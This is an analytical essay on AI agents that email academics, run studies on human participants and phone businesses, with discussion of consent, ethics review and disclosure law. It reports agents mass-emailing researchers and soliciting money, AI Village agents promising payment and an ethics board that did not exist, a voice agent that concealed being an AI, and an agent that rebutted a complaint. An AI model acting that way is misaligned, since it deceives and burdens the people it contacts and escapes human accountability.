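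The agent had been open about being an AI, and Barnett considered its proposal well-meaning. He was still right to refuse, because the agent could not strictly keep its promise. Even if it followed its instructions perfectly, any data he sent would leave his control. A file he emailed to the agent would become part of the record sent to the model at every step, so it would reach the platform and the company running the model before the agent did anything else with it. The agent might also store parts of the file in its memory or mention them in notes to other agents.

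When researchers share unpublished data with strangers, they usually exchange documents first. The applicant belongs to an institution, an ethics committee may have approved the project, and an agreement sets out who may see the data, where it is stored and when it must be deleted. If the applicant breaks the agreement, the data's owner can complain to the institution or go to court. An agent can draft such an agreement but cannot be held to it, so someone with a legal identity has to sign. The agent's email to Barnett offered only a promise from the software.

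The people named in the data also have an interest. A paper listed as a suspected fraud may turn out to be genuine, and an untested accusation could badly harm its authors. They have no say in Barnett's correspondence and depend on him to be careful.

ColonistOne's requests were much safer in this respect because it asked for an opinion and a reading list, which a researcher can supply without exposing anyone else. Little harm follows if the opinion ends up in a database in another country. A researcher asked for unpublished data, however, needs to know the operator's name before considering the request.

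### More than 50 messages to Jeff Sebo

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, works on the ethics of how people treat AI systems. He told Koebler that he began noticing emails from iLands agents on 9 September and estimated that he received about 40 over the following week. An earlier post of his mentioned at least 30, and Mint, citing *Nature*, reported more than 50 in a week. The counts seem to differ because they were made at different times as more emails arrived. Nearly all the messages opened with a reference to his research. Some then asked questions, but most asked for money, as a donation or as payment for work.

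Fifty messages at two minutes each take an hour and 40 minutes. ColonistOne's daily cap would not have protected Sebo, because no single agent needs to send him more than one email. He is an obvious person to contact for any agent that searches for academics interested in AI, and thousands of agents can run the same search. A limit protects him only if it counts the messages each recipient gets from all agents on the platform.

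Tang apologised to Sebo publicly. He wrote that the company's review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails", but he accepted that the burden on recipients was just as real. iLands added an unsubscribe option, which Koebler confirms can block either one agent or all of them. Tang said the company was still reviewing rate limits, controls to stop further contact and a way to keep several agents from approaching the same person.

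The first part of this answer matters little even if it is accurate. iLands built a system in which agents run out of tokens and can earn more by selling to people, and it gave them a way to send email. The agents were likely to write to strangers even if nobody ordered them to. By the test applied to Parnell, users who watch their agents do this and keep buying tokens have also accepted it, and so has a platform that knows about it and keeps delivering the mail.

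The practical measures are better, particularly the option to block every iLands agent at once. The company should be able to enforce this, since all the emails described in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) came from an iLands domain. But opting out works only after the first message has arrived, and it doesn't block agents from other platforms.

Lijin Chen, a co-founder, told *Nature* that the company had not expected agents to look for research partners and that she knew of no successful partnership. She pointed to spam filters, platform rules, a way for agents to report one another and the safety measures in the underlying models. Mint reports that she also conceded these don't guarantee an agent will behave, especially if its user is trying to make it misbehave. The spam filters were evidently not enough in September, when ordinary use was filling inboxes.

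### The emails to Cameron Berg, Toby Ord and Henry Shevlin

Other agents also chose recipients by what they had published. *The New York Times* reported three cases, which Entrepreneur's *Researchers Studying AI Consciousness Are Getting Strange Emails* retells. An agent named "Isabella Cognita" wrote to Cameron Berg, who runs the non-profit Reciprocal Research, to offer its perspective for his work, and said it ran on Claude Opus 5. The name was invented, but the email identified the sender as an AI, so it did not pass the agent off as a human. An agent asked Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on AI and philanthropy, to help finance its continued existence, telling him that he had "thought carefully about AI welfare economics".

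An agent wrote to Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, about his paper "Three Frameworks for AI Mentality" months before Berg heard from one. Fast Company Middle East's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* may describe the same email. It dates the email to late February, when Shevlin was at Cambridge, and traces it to a system built at Stanford. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* quotes one agent assuring the recipient that it was not trying to convince them of anything.

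Berg, who has received "quite a few" such emails, takes them as a sign that the systems have an autonomous interest in the subject. But the emails alone cannot establish that the idea came from the agents. A user who gives an agent a curious, philosophical personality has come close to asking it to write to a philosopher. Recipients almost never see an agent's instructions, so they usually can't tell how much the operator chose.

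### Recipients who answered and recipients who objected

Some people benefited from these exchanges. Dozens of academics answered ColonistOne in detail, by its own account, and several told it that it was wrong. Parnell speaks of friendships. iLands advertises the case of Pip, an agent that wrote to Shevlin looking for work and received a reply and a paid commission. An email from an agent is close to research material for Berg. But most of these reports come from people with a stake in the agents, and the replies to ColonistOne also included anger, requests to stop and attempts to break it.

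The objectors had different complaints. Sebo received too many messages and did not know how to respond to them. Ernie Smith, the freelance writer behind Tedium, received over a dozen offers in three days to do his research for around $25. The agents sending them were competing for the work he lives on. The first email, from "Leo Ashford", corrected a poem on his website and then made a sales pitch. Smith found the emails insulting, and good research would not have helped him.

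About 97% of ColonistOne's emails got no answer. The people who didn't answer were not necessarily indifferent, since Sebo's reasons for not replying show that a person can object and stay silent. The 60 who replied chose to, so their satisfaction doesn't show what the other recipients thought. Even if all of those exchanges went well, ColonistOne sent about 35 unanswered emails for each reply.

There is a respectable argument for letting agents write to academics. Universities publish professors' addresses partly so that strangers can ask about their work, and many academics regard answering as part of the job. A precise question from an AI may deserve an answer more than a vague one from a student. This argument supports a single letter like the one to von Hardenberg, provided the sender has first looked for the answer elsewhere. It is a much weaker justification for sending 2,150 letters,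 and it doesn't justify asking for money.

ColonistOne claimed to be active on more than 120 platforms and could have posted the same two questions there instead. It would probably have heard from fewer specialists, since an ecologist in Pavia is unlikely to read a forum for AI agents, but the people who answered would have volunteered their time.

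## AI systems that ran studies on human participants

Psychologists can find participants on Prolific, an online platform where people sign up to receive study invitations and researchers pay those who take part. Prolific also accepts instructions from software, so an AI agent can recruit there while contacting only people who signed up for invitations.

### Explore Science: 288 participants and three papers

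Explore Science, a company in Brisbane, built a system of more than 50 cooperating agents that takes a psychology study from the first idea to a finished paper. Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Closing the empirical loop* (first released as *Virtuous Machines*) that the system "autonomously designed and executed three psychological studies". Several of the researchers work for the company, which also funded the research. Their description of the method shows that people kept control of most steps that directly affected participants.

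The system chose the research questions, searched the literature, calculated how many participants it needed and wrote a preregistration, a document that fixes the hypotheses and the analysis before any data are collected. It then wrote the code that created a draft study on Prolific, including the rules on who could take part. Once the data were in, it spent an average of eight and a half hours on the analysis and wrote the papers. Each project took about 17 hours of computing and cost $114, not counting payments to participants.

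The researchers chose the tasks: remembering the angles of bars on a screen, mentally rotating shapes, and rating how vivid one's mental images are. They gave the system a finished web page with the participant information and the consent form. Bellberry, an Australian ethics committee, approved the research. The system could have opened the study with a single command, but the researchers checked the draft and published it by hand, and two experimenters monitored messages from participants during data collection.

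Of the 288 people who took part, 277 supplied usable data. According to the first paper the system wrote, participants were aged 18 to 35, spent 52 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, or just under £8 each. The paper also gives the number who completed the study as 287, which conflicts with Wehr and colleagues' report that ten did not finish. Payments to participants came to about $4,500, roughly 40 times the cost of running the system for one study. ColonistOne's operator did not have to pay for each participant, but an operator who does has a reason to recruit no more than the study needs.

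Wehr and colleagues report no harm to participants, but expert reviewers found problems in the papers: misdescribed theories, claims that the data did not support, and confusion over whether a threshold was 70% or 65%. The system calculated that its third study needed 566 participants, but it reused the 277 from the first study instead.

### AUTO-PSYCH: an agent that launched its own experiments

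In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) at Stanford let an AI agent run its experiments itself. Participants judged which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. The agent picked the sequences, put the experiment online, recruited people through Prolific, downloaded their answers and used them to design the next round. It ran nine rounds of 40 participants and paid each participant $1 for about three and a half minutes, or $17 an hour. People could take part more than once, so there may have been fewer than 360 individuals.

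Stanford's research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US, had approved the protocol. Separate software added the approved consent form to the start of each experiment, and the agent's instructions forbade it to write or paraphrase any consent wording. A leftover label in those instructions, "prevent models from adding a second consent form", suggests that earlier versions had added one.

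The label was there because someone had made a mistake when merging two versions of the instructions. The same mistake gave the agent contradictory instructions on whether to vary which sequence appeared on the left. Prystawski and colleagues inspected the code and found that the agent had followed the correct version every time.

The board could approve nine experiments before they existed because only the sequences changed between them, while the wording, layout and order had to stay the same. A personal agent's user might set a similar advance limit on spending. The board's limit is much tighter than instructions such as "market the site" or "do random acts of kindness".

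### AI Village: 39 responses and no experiment

Sage gave the agents in its AI Village a similar task with far less preparation. On day 160 of the project, before its agents sent mass emails to charities and programmers, it asked six models to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects within two weeks. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* is Sage's account of the experiment. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* adds details, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that page too.

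The agents decided to study how far people trust recommendations from an AI. They planned 90 variations, with 18 experimental conditions in each of five scenarios, and calculated that they needed 126 participants. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented rooms, staff and time slots for in-person sessions. GPT-5 drafted a survey that promised payment and referred to an ethics review board, but there was no money or board. GPT-5 never showed the survey to anyone.

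Sage's staff sent three messages to keep the agents from misleading people. The agents had no money for participants and no ethics approval, and they couldn't promise confidentiality because the Village is public. According to AI Digest, the agents then removed the promise of confidentiality and warned participants that anyone could read their answers. The staff also paid for a larger survey account and reminded the agents that they could recruit through email and Twitter. The agents wrote the final survey and recruitment messages and analysed the responses.

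The agents collected 39 responses. Sonnet 3.7 first recruited by email, mostly using addresses it had made up, and then posted on Twitter. The post probably brought in most of the participants, since AI Digest reports that more than 25 emails to professors recruited almost no one. The participants were evidently unpaid.

The agents then found that they had not run an experiment, because Claude Opus 4.1 had never built the step that sorted participants into the 18 conditions. They had planned to sort people by the last digit of their birth year, which the survey asked for. With no groups to compare, the data could not answer the question. Tekofsky notes that students often make similar mistakes in their first experiment, but students usually have a supervisor who looks at the survey before it goes out. An ethics board would also have had reason to look, because even a small demand on people's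 time is hard to justify if the study can't produce a result.

### What informed consent requires

Informed consent in research means that a person freely agrees to take part after learning what the study involves. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) states that the purpose of consent is to respect participants' autonomy. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026) describes an ordinary example, in which paid raters read a document before each session. It covered the study's purpose and procedure, the expected risks (mild fatigue from looking at a screen) and the right to withdraw without penalty. A complete form also names someone to answer questions and handle complaints.

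An agent can write a clear statement of a study's purpose, but keeping that statement true is harder if the agent can change its research question. Participants in Explore Science's first study supplied data for three studies, and the system developed the hypotheses for the other two afterwards. Whether their consent covered all three depends on how broadly the researchers had worded the consent form. A person has to decide beforehand which later uses the form allows, and then restrict the agent to those uses.

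Risks are harder for an agent to identify. It can list the familiar ones, but the Village's agents, who did all their work in public, missed the obvious risk that strangers could read the answers. An open conversation adds risks that nobody can list. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) tested an AI system that interviewed people about their mental health, and its ethics review took longer because no one could specify in advance how the conversation would go. The researchers built in a safety stop that showed the participant a fixed referral message, halted the automatic diagnosis and flagged the session for a person to review. Software can trigger such a stop, but someone responsible has to decide beforehand which risks are acceptable.

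Withdrawal is easy to automate while a session is running. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of how people set permissions for an AI assistant, participants could stop by closing the page. Withdrawing answers later is harder because somebody with access to the database has to find and delete them, and no one can take back a response that strangers have already read on a public website.

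A person to complain to is the one element that an agent cannot supply. It can sort the mailbox and forward messages, but a participant who thinks the agent misled her needs someone who can overrule it, stop the study and pay her what she is owed. When a professor complained to ColonistOne's operator, ColonistOne wrote to the professor to criticise the complaint. A complaint to the ethics board that GPT-5 made up would have reached nobody at all. Wehr and colleagues are enthusiastic about autonomous research but accept that current publishing rules require identifiable human authors to answer for a paper.

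Standard consent forms were written before anyone had to ask whether an AI designed the study. The form in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* did explain that the interviewer was an AI system and not a therapist or physician. Wehr and colleagues do not report whether anyone told their participants about the system's role. Disclosure probably mattered little there, since people had built every page the participants saw. It matters more when an agent writes the questions or decides what happens to the answers. The Common Rule, the American federal regulation on human research, requires researchers to give the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. Some people would want to know about an AI's role, which a consent form can explain in one sentence.

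### When a board has to review a study

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts or supports. An institutional review board (IRB) must approve this research unless it is exempt, as many simple surveys are. Most American universities also review research without federal funding, and the Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for trials of drugs and medical devices. A private operator not covered by any of these requirements usually doesn't have to consult a board. A few states go further. Maryland, for example, extends the federal rules to all research on human subjects. Outside medicine, Britain and Australia also rely largely on universities and funders to require review.

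Many enquiries would not count as research on human subjects even at a university. Under the Common Rule, research is a systematic investigation meant to produce generalisable knowledge, and a human subject is someone about whom the researcher obtains information. An agent that phones 50 clinics for their prices is collecting facts about clinics. If it also records how patiently each receptionist answers, so that its operator can draw general conclusions, it is studying the receptionists. They would hear the same questions in both cases and could tell the difference only by seeing the operator's instructions.

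Unless federal money paid for the Village's experiment, Sage probably had no duty to seek approval from a review board. Its staff did some of a board's work by correcting the false promises, but they also wanted the experiment to go ahead. Review boards exist partly because people who want a project to go ahead are poor judges of it.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a study that collected 121 complete submissions. The researchers had no access to an ethics review board, so the study received neither a review nor a formal exemption. They still obtained informed consent, told participants that they would not record names or contact details, and paid $10 for about 11 minutes. These measures were voluntary, and participants had no independent body to turn to if the protections failed.

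Explore Science is also a private company, and it sought review from Bellberry, which reviews studies for outside organisations. Independent boards in the United States offer a similar service for a fee. The gap in ethics review therefore comes more from the lack of a legal requirement than from a lack of boards. An operator whose agent can finish a project in 17 hours may not want to wait weeks for voluntary approval.

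Recruiting participants online in another country is also easier than getting ethics review there. A study of Afghan women who talked to a chatbot, in *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025), had approval from a committee at Kyoto University but none from Afghanistan. Local review was not feasible because the government lacked international recognition and imposed restrictions on women.

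### Whether an agent under review treats people better

A reviewed agent is arguably preferable to an informal human inquiry. Someone who phones local clinics for a blog post, or asks colleagues what they earn, rarely explains the purpose properly and almost never pays. AUTO-PSYCH's participants all saw the same approved form, received a dollar for a few minutes of their time and could leave. An agent won't skip the form because it is tired. It can also work with less personal information than a human interviewer would pick up. Explore Science's system, for example, never had access to identifying information about participants.

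Comparing an agent that has a review board with a person who doesn't changes two things at once. Without review, the Village's agents prepared to promise money, confidentiality and ethics approval that they did not have. A careless amateur might forget to mention confidentiality but would rarely make up an ethics board. With review, a human researcher at Stanford could have used the same form and paid the same dollar. Participants were treated well mostly because of the board, the recruitment platform and the fixed template. None of these studies compared how participants fared with an agent and with a person, so the agent's own contribution, if any, is unmeasured.

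Consistency is the most plausible advantage of having AI systems run studies, but it also means that a mistake in a template reaches every participant. AUTO-PSYCH completed some rounds of 40 people in 25 minutes, which leaves little time to notice a bad question after launch. Explore Science's manual check before publication seems worth the extra effort to catch one.

Approval does not guarantee that participants are treated well either. A board can waive consent, and *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* notes that participants in many online social challenge studies do not know they are taking part. The approved form in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* promised participants an analytical report after the study, and the researchers did not return individual reports while it was under way.

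The case for the reviewed agent is also strongest in low-risk studies. Tasks with coin flips and tilted bars are unlikely to upset anyone, and a board can read the full page beforehand. An agent that interviews people about an illness or an employer writes most of its questions during the conversation, so a board can approve only the topics, the limits and the conditions for stopping. A person also has to be available when the agent stops.

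## Rachel and Muse: agents that telephone businesses

Over St Patrick's weekend in March 2026, an AI agent called Rachel phoned bar staff across Ireland and asked what a pint of Guinness cost. Unlike the participants on Prolific, the staff had not signed up to take part. Rachel spoke in a friendly female voice with a Northern Irish accent. Matt Cortland, an American AI engineer in London who used to own pubs, built the agent. He had paid €7.80 for a pint in Dublin and then found that Ireland's Central Statistics Office had stopped tracking the price in 2011. Rachel made more than 3,000 calls and collected over 1,000 prices, which Cortland published online as the "Guinndex".

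### From a phone number to a price

Cortland gave his most detailed account to Tech.eu's *Meet Rachel*. The calls worked as follows:

1. Cortland listed over 5,200 pubs in all 32 counties, including the six in Northern Ireland, from Google's database of places. More than 3,000 of them had a phone number.
2. Twilio, a company that connects software to the phone network, handled the dialling. Cortland used an old Irish SIM card, so staff presumably saw an Irish number.
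3. When someone picked up, a voice-agent platform from the company ElevenLabs held the conversation. Such a platform turns the other person's speech into text, passes the text to a language model and reads the model's reply aloud. It also has to judge when the other person has finished speaking, because a long pause or an interruption gives the machine away.
4. The platform produced a transcript, and Anthropic's model Claude extracted the price from it.

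Cortland put most of his work into making Rachel believable. He tried dozens of voices before choosing the accent, which he modelled on Rachel Duffy, a winner of the television show *The Traitors*. He also shortened the script. Early versions repeated the price and asked whether it was right, but this lengthened the calls and gave people time to become suspicious. The final version asked for the price, said thanks and hung up.

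That change made the prices less reliable, because confirming the figure was the only check during the call. A bartender at Doogies in Enniskillen told Rachel that a pint cost £25, then offered it for £5. Claude had to recognise the joke from the transcript alone. Tech.eu concedes that the cheapest pint in the first version of the index, €3 at a bar in Galway, may have been another joke. Cortland calls the prices "verified", but for most of them this can only mean that someone stated the price over the phone.

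### Which figures to trust

By Cortland's count, 2,052 pubs answered and about half of those gave a price. SlashGear's *Engineer Launches Genius AI Scheme* reports that Rachel called over 6,000 pubs, but that is more than Cortland had on his list. Twilio's *Matt Cortland*, a speaker biography, also reports over 3,000 calls in a single weekend, so 3,000 is the better figure for March.

Lagonsin (2026), in *Twilio voice AI builds Guinness price index across pubs*, reports 6,554 verified prices across Ireland and the UK by June. Lagonsin attributes the total to phone calls and relies largely on Cortland and Twilio, which sells the phone service. However, the website had been accepting prices from the public since March, so drinkers and publicans may have submitted some of the 6,554.

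Tech.eu reported an average price of €5.95. Angelo (2026) checked it on 30 March for the *Fortune* article *A man used AI to call 3,000 Irish bartenders*, and it was €6.01. Both figures can be right, and the difference doesn't show that pubs raised their prices, because the average changes whenever somebody adds or corrects an entry.

There is little evidence that they lowered prices either. The headline of Angelo's article says pubs are cutting prices to compete, but the article reports no dramatic shift. Its one example, which comes from Cortland, is a publican who took 40 cents off a pint and updated his own entry.

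The calls cost about €200, or roughly 7 cents a call and 20 cents for each price collected, not counting what Cortland describes as a lot of his own time. If each answered call took a minute, pub staff spent a total of about 34 hours on the phone, on one of the busiest weekends of their year. Cortland jokingly apologised to everyone he had "tortured".

### What the bar staff knew

Only a handful of people seemed to realise that Rachel was an AI. Angelo read some of the transcripts and came to the same view. But nobody surveyed the staff afterwards, and a bartender who noticed but answered anyway would look the same in a transcript as one who had no idea.

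Cortland designed Rachel to confirm that it was an AI if anyone asked. Tech.eu reports this feature, but nobody asks the question in the exchanges it quotes, so how Rachel answered in practice is undocumented. When staff asked what the call was about, Rachel truthfully replied that it was putting together "a wee price comparison list". It gave the same answer to the bartender at Buddy's Bar in Tipperary, who had asked for the caller's name and responded by swearing.

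Disclosure on request protects only people who are already suspicious, and Cortland had put much of his effort into preventing suspicion. Rachel also falsely said "we were lookin' to come in for a wee drink", a line that Cortland said the accent made sound completely natural. Some staff were kind to the customer they thought was calling. At Malzard's in Kilkenny the bartender offered to buy her a pint if she couldn't afford one, and at Drumlane Bar in Cavan a man who worked in the kitchen went behind the bar to check the price. Rachel was an invented identity of the kind that a news outlet later used to get interviews, but this fell short of pretexting because Rachel asked only for a price.

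The pubs, like the clinic that prints its number, had arguably consented to be contacted. Their staff had not agreed to have their remarks transcribed, let alone published, yet journalists received quotations that included swearing and named the pub. If a village pub had only one person on shift, its regulars would know who had said it.

Pat Hayes, the owner of The Arch Bar in Thurles, was amused when he learned what Rachel was. He approved of the index because customers want to know prices before they walk in. His view deserves some weight because he took one of the calls, but he was one of 2,052 people who answered, and he spoke as an owner. An employee whose joke ended up in the press might feel differently.

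### Agents that call for one customer

Cortland wanted one answer from thousands of pubs, whereas consumer products serve many users who each want something from one business or a few. Google demonstrated the idea in 2018 with Duplex, which said "umm" and "ahh" as it booked a salon appointment. On 16 July 2025, Google began offering to call local businesses for everyone who used its search engine in the United States (Stein, 2025, *More advanced AI capabilities are coming to Search*). Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 (Axios, 2026, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*) and added calls for paying subscribers that autumn. Grok Bot, the agent from Elon Musk's AI company, followed within weeks. All of these services call only American numbers.

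| Service | Available since | What the person who answers hears | How a business can stop the calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's calls from Search | July 2025 | An automated system is calling for a user | Say so during the call, or change a setting |
| Google's Call for Me | 24 September 2026, as a preview | An AI assistant is calling for the user | No separate route reported |
| Grok Bot | Announced 25 October 2026, open to users by 3 November | A virtual assistant is calling for the user, and may record | Ask, but the provider need not comply |
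| Muse | Autumn 2026, for subscribers | In one published call: it is calling for a user and transcribing | No route reported |

According to Thubron's *Hate calling businesses?*, Google says that every call from Search opens by announcing that it is automated. Google monitors and records the calls. A business can stop them by saying "Please stop calling my business" or by turning them off in its Business Profile, where it manages its Google Maps entry. Google also limits how often it calls for the same information and avoids calling late at night or early in the morning. The limit on repeat calls gives businesses a protection that Jeff Sebo lacked when dozens of iLands agents emailed him.

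One request can still set off several calls. *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* (Srinivasan, 2025) describes a version for shops in which the user answers a few questions about a toy or gadget and Google calls nearby stores to ask about stock, price and promotions. The user then gets a summary by text or email.

Call for Me, by contrast, dials from the user's own phone and number, as The Indian Express' *Google's Gemini AI assistant can now call businesses for you* explains, and needs the user's approval before it shares personal information. The user can follow a live transcript and take over at any time. Lilly (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini Can Call Businesses And Wait On Hold* that the assistant introduces itself as an AI speaking for the user. However, a business that blocks the number also blocks the customer's own calls.

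Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* require every call to include a disclosure that a virtual assistant is making it on the user's behalf, and users may not turn this off. The rule is good, but its wording is weak because "virtual assistant" is also the job title of a person who does office work remotely. A receptionist could hear the full disclosure and still think she was talking to a human.

Under the same terms, the bot may call only "people who have agreed to hear from it", and the user is responsible for getting that agreement. The product's promoters do not seem to expect users to do this. Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s Grok Bot is picking up the phone now* (2026) describes the calls that Musk recommended. In one, a user's bot spent 25 minutes on the phone with the cable company Comcast, turned down three extra products, used a competitor's offer as leverage and, after pausing for the user's approval,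 cut the bill from $84 to $45 a month. Another bot got a child a same-day doctor's appointment. Probably neither user first asked the business whether it would accept a call from an AI.

Under the terms, everyone who signs up consents to receive calls in an AI-generated voice from other users' bots. Few users will have noticed this clause, and a receptionist who has never used Grok Bot has not consented. If she asks the bot to stop calling, the provider "may" honour her request.

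**Muse.** The best available example of a Muse call comes from Matt Schlicht, a Meta employee whose agent called a Volvo dealership and waited 15 minutes on hold. According to Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026), Muse told the dealership that it was calling on Schlicht's behalf and transcribing the call, but did not explicitly identify itself as an AI. Schlicht published a recreation of the call, and one call cannot establish what Muse usually does. It does show that an agent can disclose its customer and the transcription without explicitly saying that it is an AI, the fact that matters most to some recipients.

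Saving time is hardly a reason to avoid telling a business that the caller is automated. In Google's sample script for calls about opening hours, one sentence covers both this and the recording: "I'm an automated service, so this call is recorded to help improve Google services."

### Rachel under Irish law, before and after August 2026

The rules for Rachel's calls would depend on when and where Cortland made them. The table assumes the same script and transcript in every case.

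| Rachel calls | Must it disclose that it is an AI? | Does it need consent to call? | Must it mention the transcript? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pub in the Republic, March 2026 | No general duty | No | Probably, under data protection law |
| The same pub, since 2 August 2026 | Yes, at the start | No | Probably, as before |
| An American bar's landline | No general federal duty, but it must name who is responsible | Not under federal law | Depends on the state |
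| An American bartender's mobile | As for the landline | Yes | Depends on the state |

In March 2026 neither Ireland nor the EU had a general rule that a machine must identify itself on the phone. EU law requires prior consent for automated marketing calls, but Rachel wasn't selling anything. Irish law on intercepting calls allows recording if one party agrees, and Cortland presumably did.

Data protection law was the bigger problem. What a bartender says is personal data if someone can work out who said it. Article 13 of the GDPR requires anyone who collects such data directly from a person to explain, at that moment, who is collecting it and why. In the final script, Rachel asked a question, said thank you and hung up without giving this explanation. Cortland worked from London, so the UK's version of the law would apply to him even if the EU's did not. Both versions exempt purely personal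 activity, but a public price index goes beyond that. He could have avoided most of the difficulty by deleting everything in the transcript except the price, though he would still have needed a short notice at the start of the call.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI. They must be told clearly and no later than the first interaction, so confirming it only when asked is not enough.

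An exception applies where the AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person in the circumstances. It would not help Cortland, because his own report that only a handful of people noticed is very strong evidence that Rachel was not obviously an AI. The Act instructs the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 50. These can clarify borderline cases, such as a robotic voice reading a menu, but Rachel is not one, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

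The Act's "provider" is roughly what the earlier sections call the developer, and its "deployer" is the operator. Cortland was probably both for Rachel. ElevenLabs supplied the platform, but he gave the agent its name, voice and script and put it to use. Living in London would not exempt him, because the Act also applies to providers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. However, staff at the pubs in Northern Ireland probably could not rely on Article 50, because those pubs are outside the EU.

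The company that provides a product like Muse has the duty to inform. If Meta offered the calls in Ireland, it would have to build in the disclosure, and a private user would have no duty under this rule. This division is sensible because one change by Meta would cover every call, while many users would forget to disclose. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

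Article 50 does not require the agent to name the person it works for, though in Rachel's case data protection law would. The Act has a separate rule for deepfakes, which are AI-generated recordings or images that resemble real people and falsely appear authentic. Cloning Rachel Duffy's voice would have raised the question of whether that rule applied, but borrowing her accent and first name does not.

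### The same calls in the United States

American federal law focuses on consent. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 prohibits calls to mobile phones in an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand or there is an emergency. It also restricts the use of such voices in calls to homes. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. This placed AI calls under the same consent rules as older robocalls, without banning them.

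These consent rules don't cover ordinary business landlines. Rachel could call a Boston bar's landline without consent, but would need consent to call a bartender's mobile with the same question. The distinction made sense in 1991, when mobile users paid for incoming calls. It is awkward now because many plumbers and dog groomers list a mobile as their only business number, and an agent that takes a number from a map can't tell whether it is a mobile without checking.

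Cortland might argue that publishing a number amounts to consent. The FCC has long accepted that people who knowingly give out a number agree to calls related to their reason for giving it. A bar lists its number so that customers can ask questions, such as what a beer costs. It is much less clear that the bar has also agreed to questions from a machine that isn't a customer, and the caller has to prove consent.

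The person called can sue for $500 per call, and a court can triple that for a knowing violation. If a quarter of Rachel's 2,052 answered calls had gone to American mobiles without consent, those 513 calls would expose Cortland to $256,500 in damages, or up to $769,500, for a project that cost €200 to run. Since Cursor makes the user of Grok Bot the "caller of record", someone whose bot rings a plumber's mobile could face the same kind of claim for fewer calls.

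Neither the Act nor the 2024 ruling requires the caller to disclose that it is an AI. But FCC rules require an artificial-voice message to state at the beginning who is responsible for the call, and to give a contact number during or after the message. Introducing itself as Rachel would not have met the identification requirement on a landline or a mobile, but giving Cortland's name would have.

In August 2024 the FCC proposed that callers should also have to disclose when a call is AI-generated, but it had not adopted the proposal by the end of 2025. The Supreme Court weakened the FCC's position on consent in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), which held that trial courts do not have to follow the agency's reading of the Act when people sue under it. A judge could now reject the FCC's 2024 ruling, although the Act's term "artificial voice" fits Rachel fairly well even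 without that ruling.

State bot laws mostly do not protect a receptionist who takes a call from a customer's AI agent, because they were written for customers dealing with a company's machine. California's law, in force since 2019, covers bots that deceive people online in order to sell something or influence a vote. Utah requires a business that uses generative AI with consumers to disclose it when they clearly ask, and Maine forbids businesses to mislead consumers into thinking that a chatbot is human.

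Older state laws may matter more. Google does not offer its calls in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska, and gives no reason. Indiana and Minnesota, at least, restrict machines that dial a number and play a message unless the person called has agreed or a live operator obtains consent first. Legislators wrote these laws with recorded sales pitches in mind, and Google may be avoiding these states because it is unclear whether a conversation with an AI counts as playing a message.

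Laws on consent to recording also vary. Federal law and most states allow a recording if one party agrees, and that party can be the caller. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's agreement for at least some calls. California requires it for confidential conversations on any phone, and for calls that involve a mobile phone whether or not they are confidential. A conversation about beer prices in a noisy bar is probably not confidential, but recording it without permission could cost $5,000 if either party is on a mobile.

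A notice at the start of the call usually solves this, because courts tend to treat someone who hears it and keeps talking as having agreed. The notice should also cover the companies whose software processes the call. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal court in California let a wiretapping claim against Google over its AI tools for call centres proceed because Google was capable of using the callers' speech for its own purposes. The claim came from people who had phoned businesses, but a receptionist could make a similar argument about a voice platform that an agent uses to phone her.

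### Whether disclosure makes businesses hang up

People who use these agents have a practical objection to disclosing that the caller is an AI. Teslarati reports that, according to one Grok Bot user, a company representative refused to cancel a subscription once it was clear that an AI was on the line. Tom's Guide writes that many businesses hang up on Muse because they are worried about spam calls or fed up with bots. A customer who has a stammer, or who can't spend 51 minutes on hold at work, has a good reason to use an agent but may get no help if the agent discloses that it is an AI.

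How often this happens is unclear, and Tom's Guide gives no figures. In *Robots Reveal Yourself*, a survey by Answering Service Care, which sells answering services, 55% of consumers reacted negatively when an AI identified itself, and 22% of that group (about 12% of all respondents) hung up at once. However, the respondents were customers dealing with a company's AI, and staff whose job is to answer the phone may be more or less patient.

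The call-tracking company Invoca provides a better indication through its analysis of Google's price enquiries to its clients between July and November 2025. *Google's AI Is Calling* (Symes, 2025) reports that businesses left 26% of the calls unanswered and gave no price in 49% of those they answered. Google's AI, which announced itself, therefore got a price from about 38% of its calls, compared with about a third for Rachel, which didn't announce itself.

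The comparison is rough because Google called plumbers, vets and garages, while Rachel called pubs on a holiday weekend, and Google's name may have helped. But Rachel's question was easier to answer. Every bartender knows the price of a pint, while many of the businesses that refused to give Google a price did so because they needed to visit the customer's home first. Disclosure may still reduce the number of answers, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that businesses won't answer an agent that says it is an AI.

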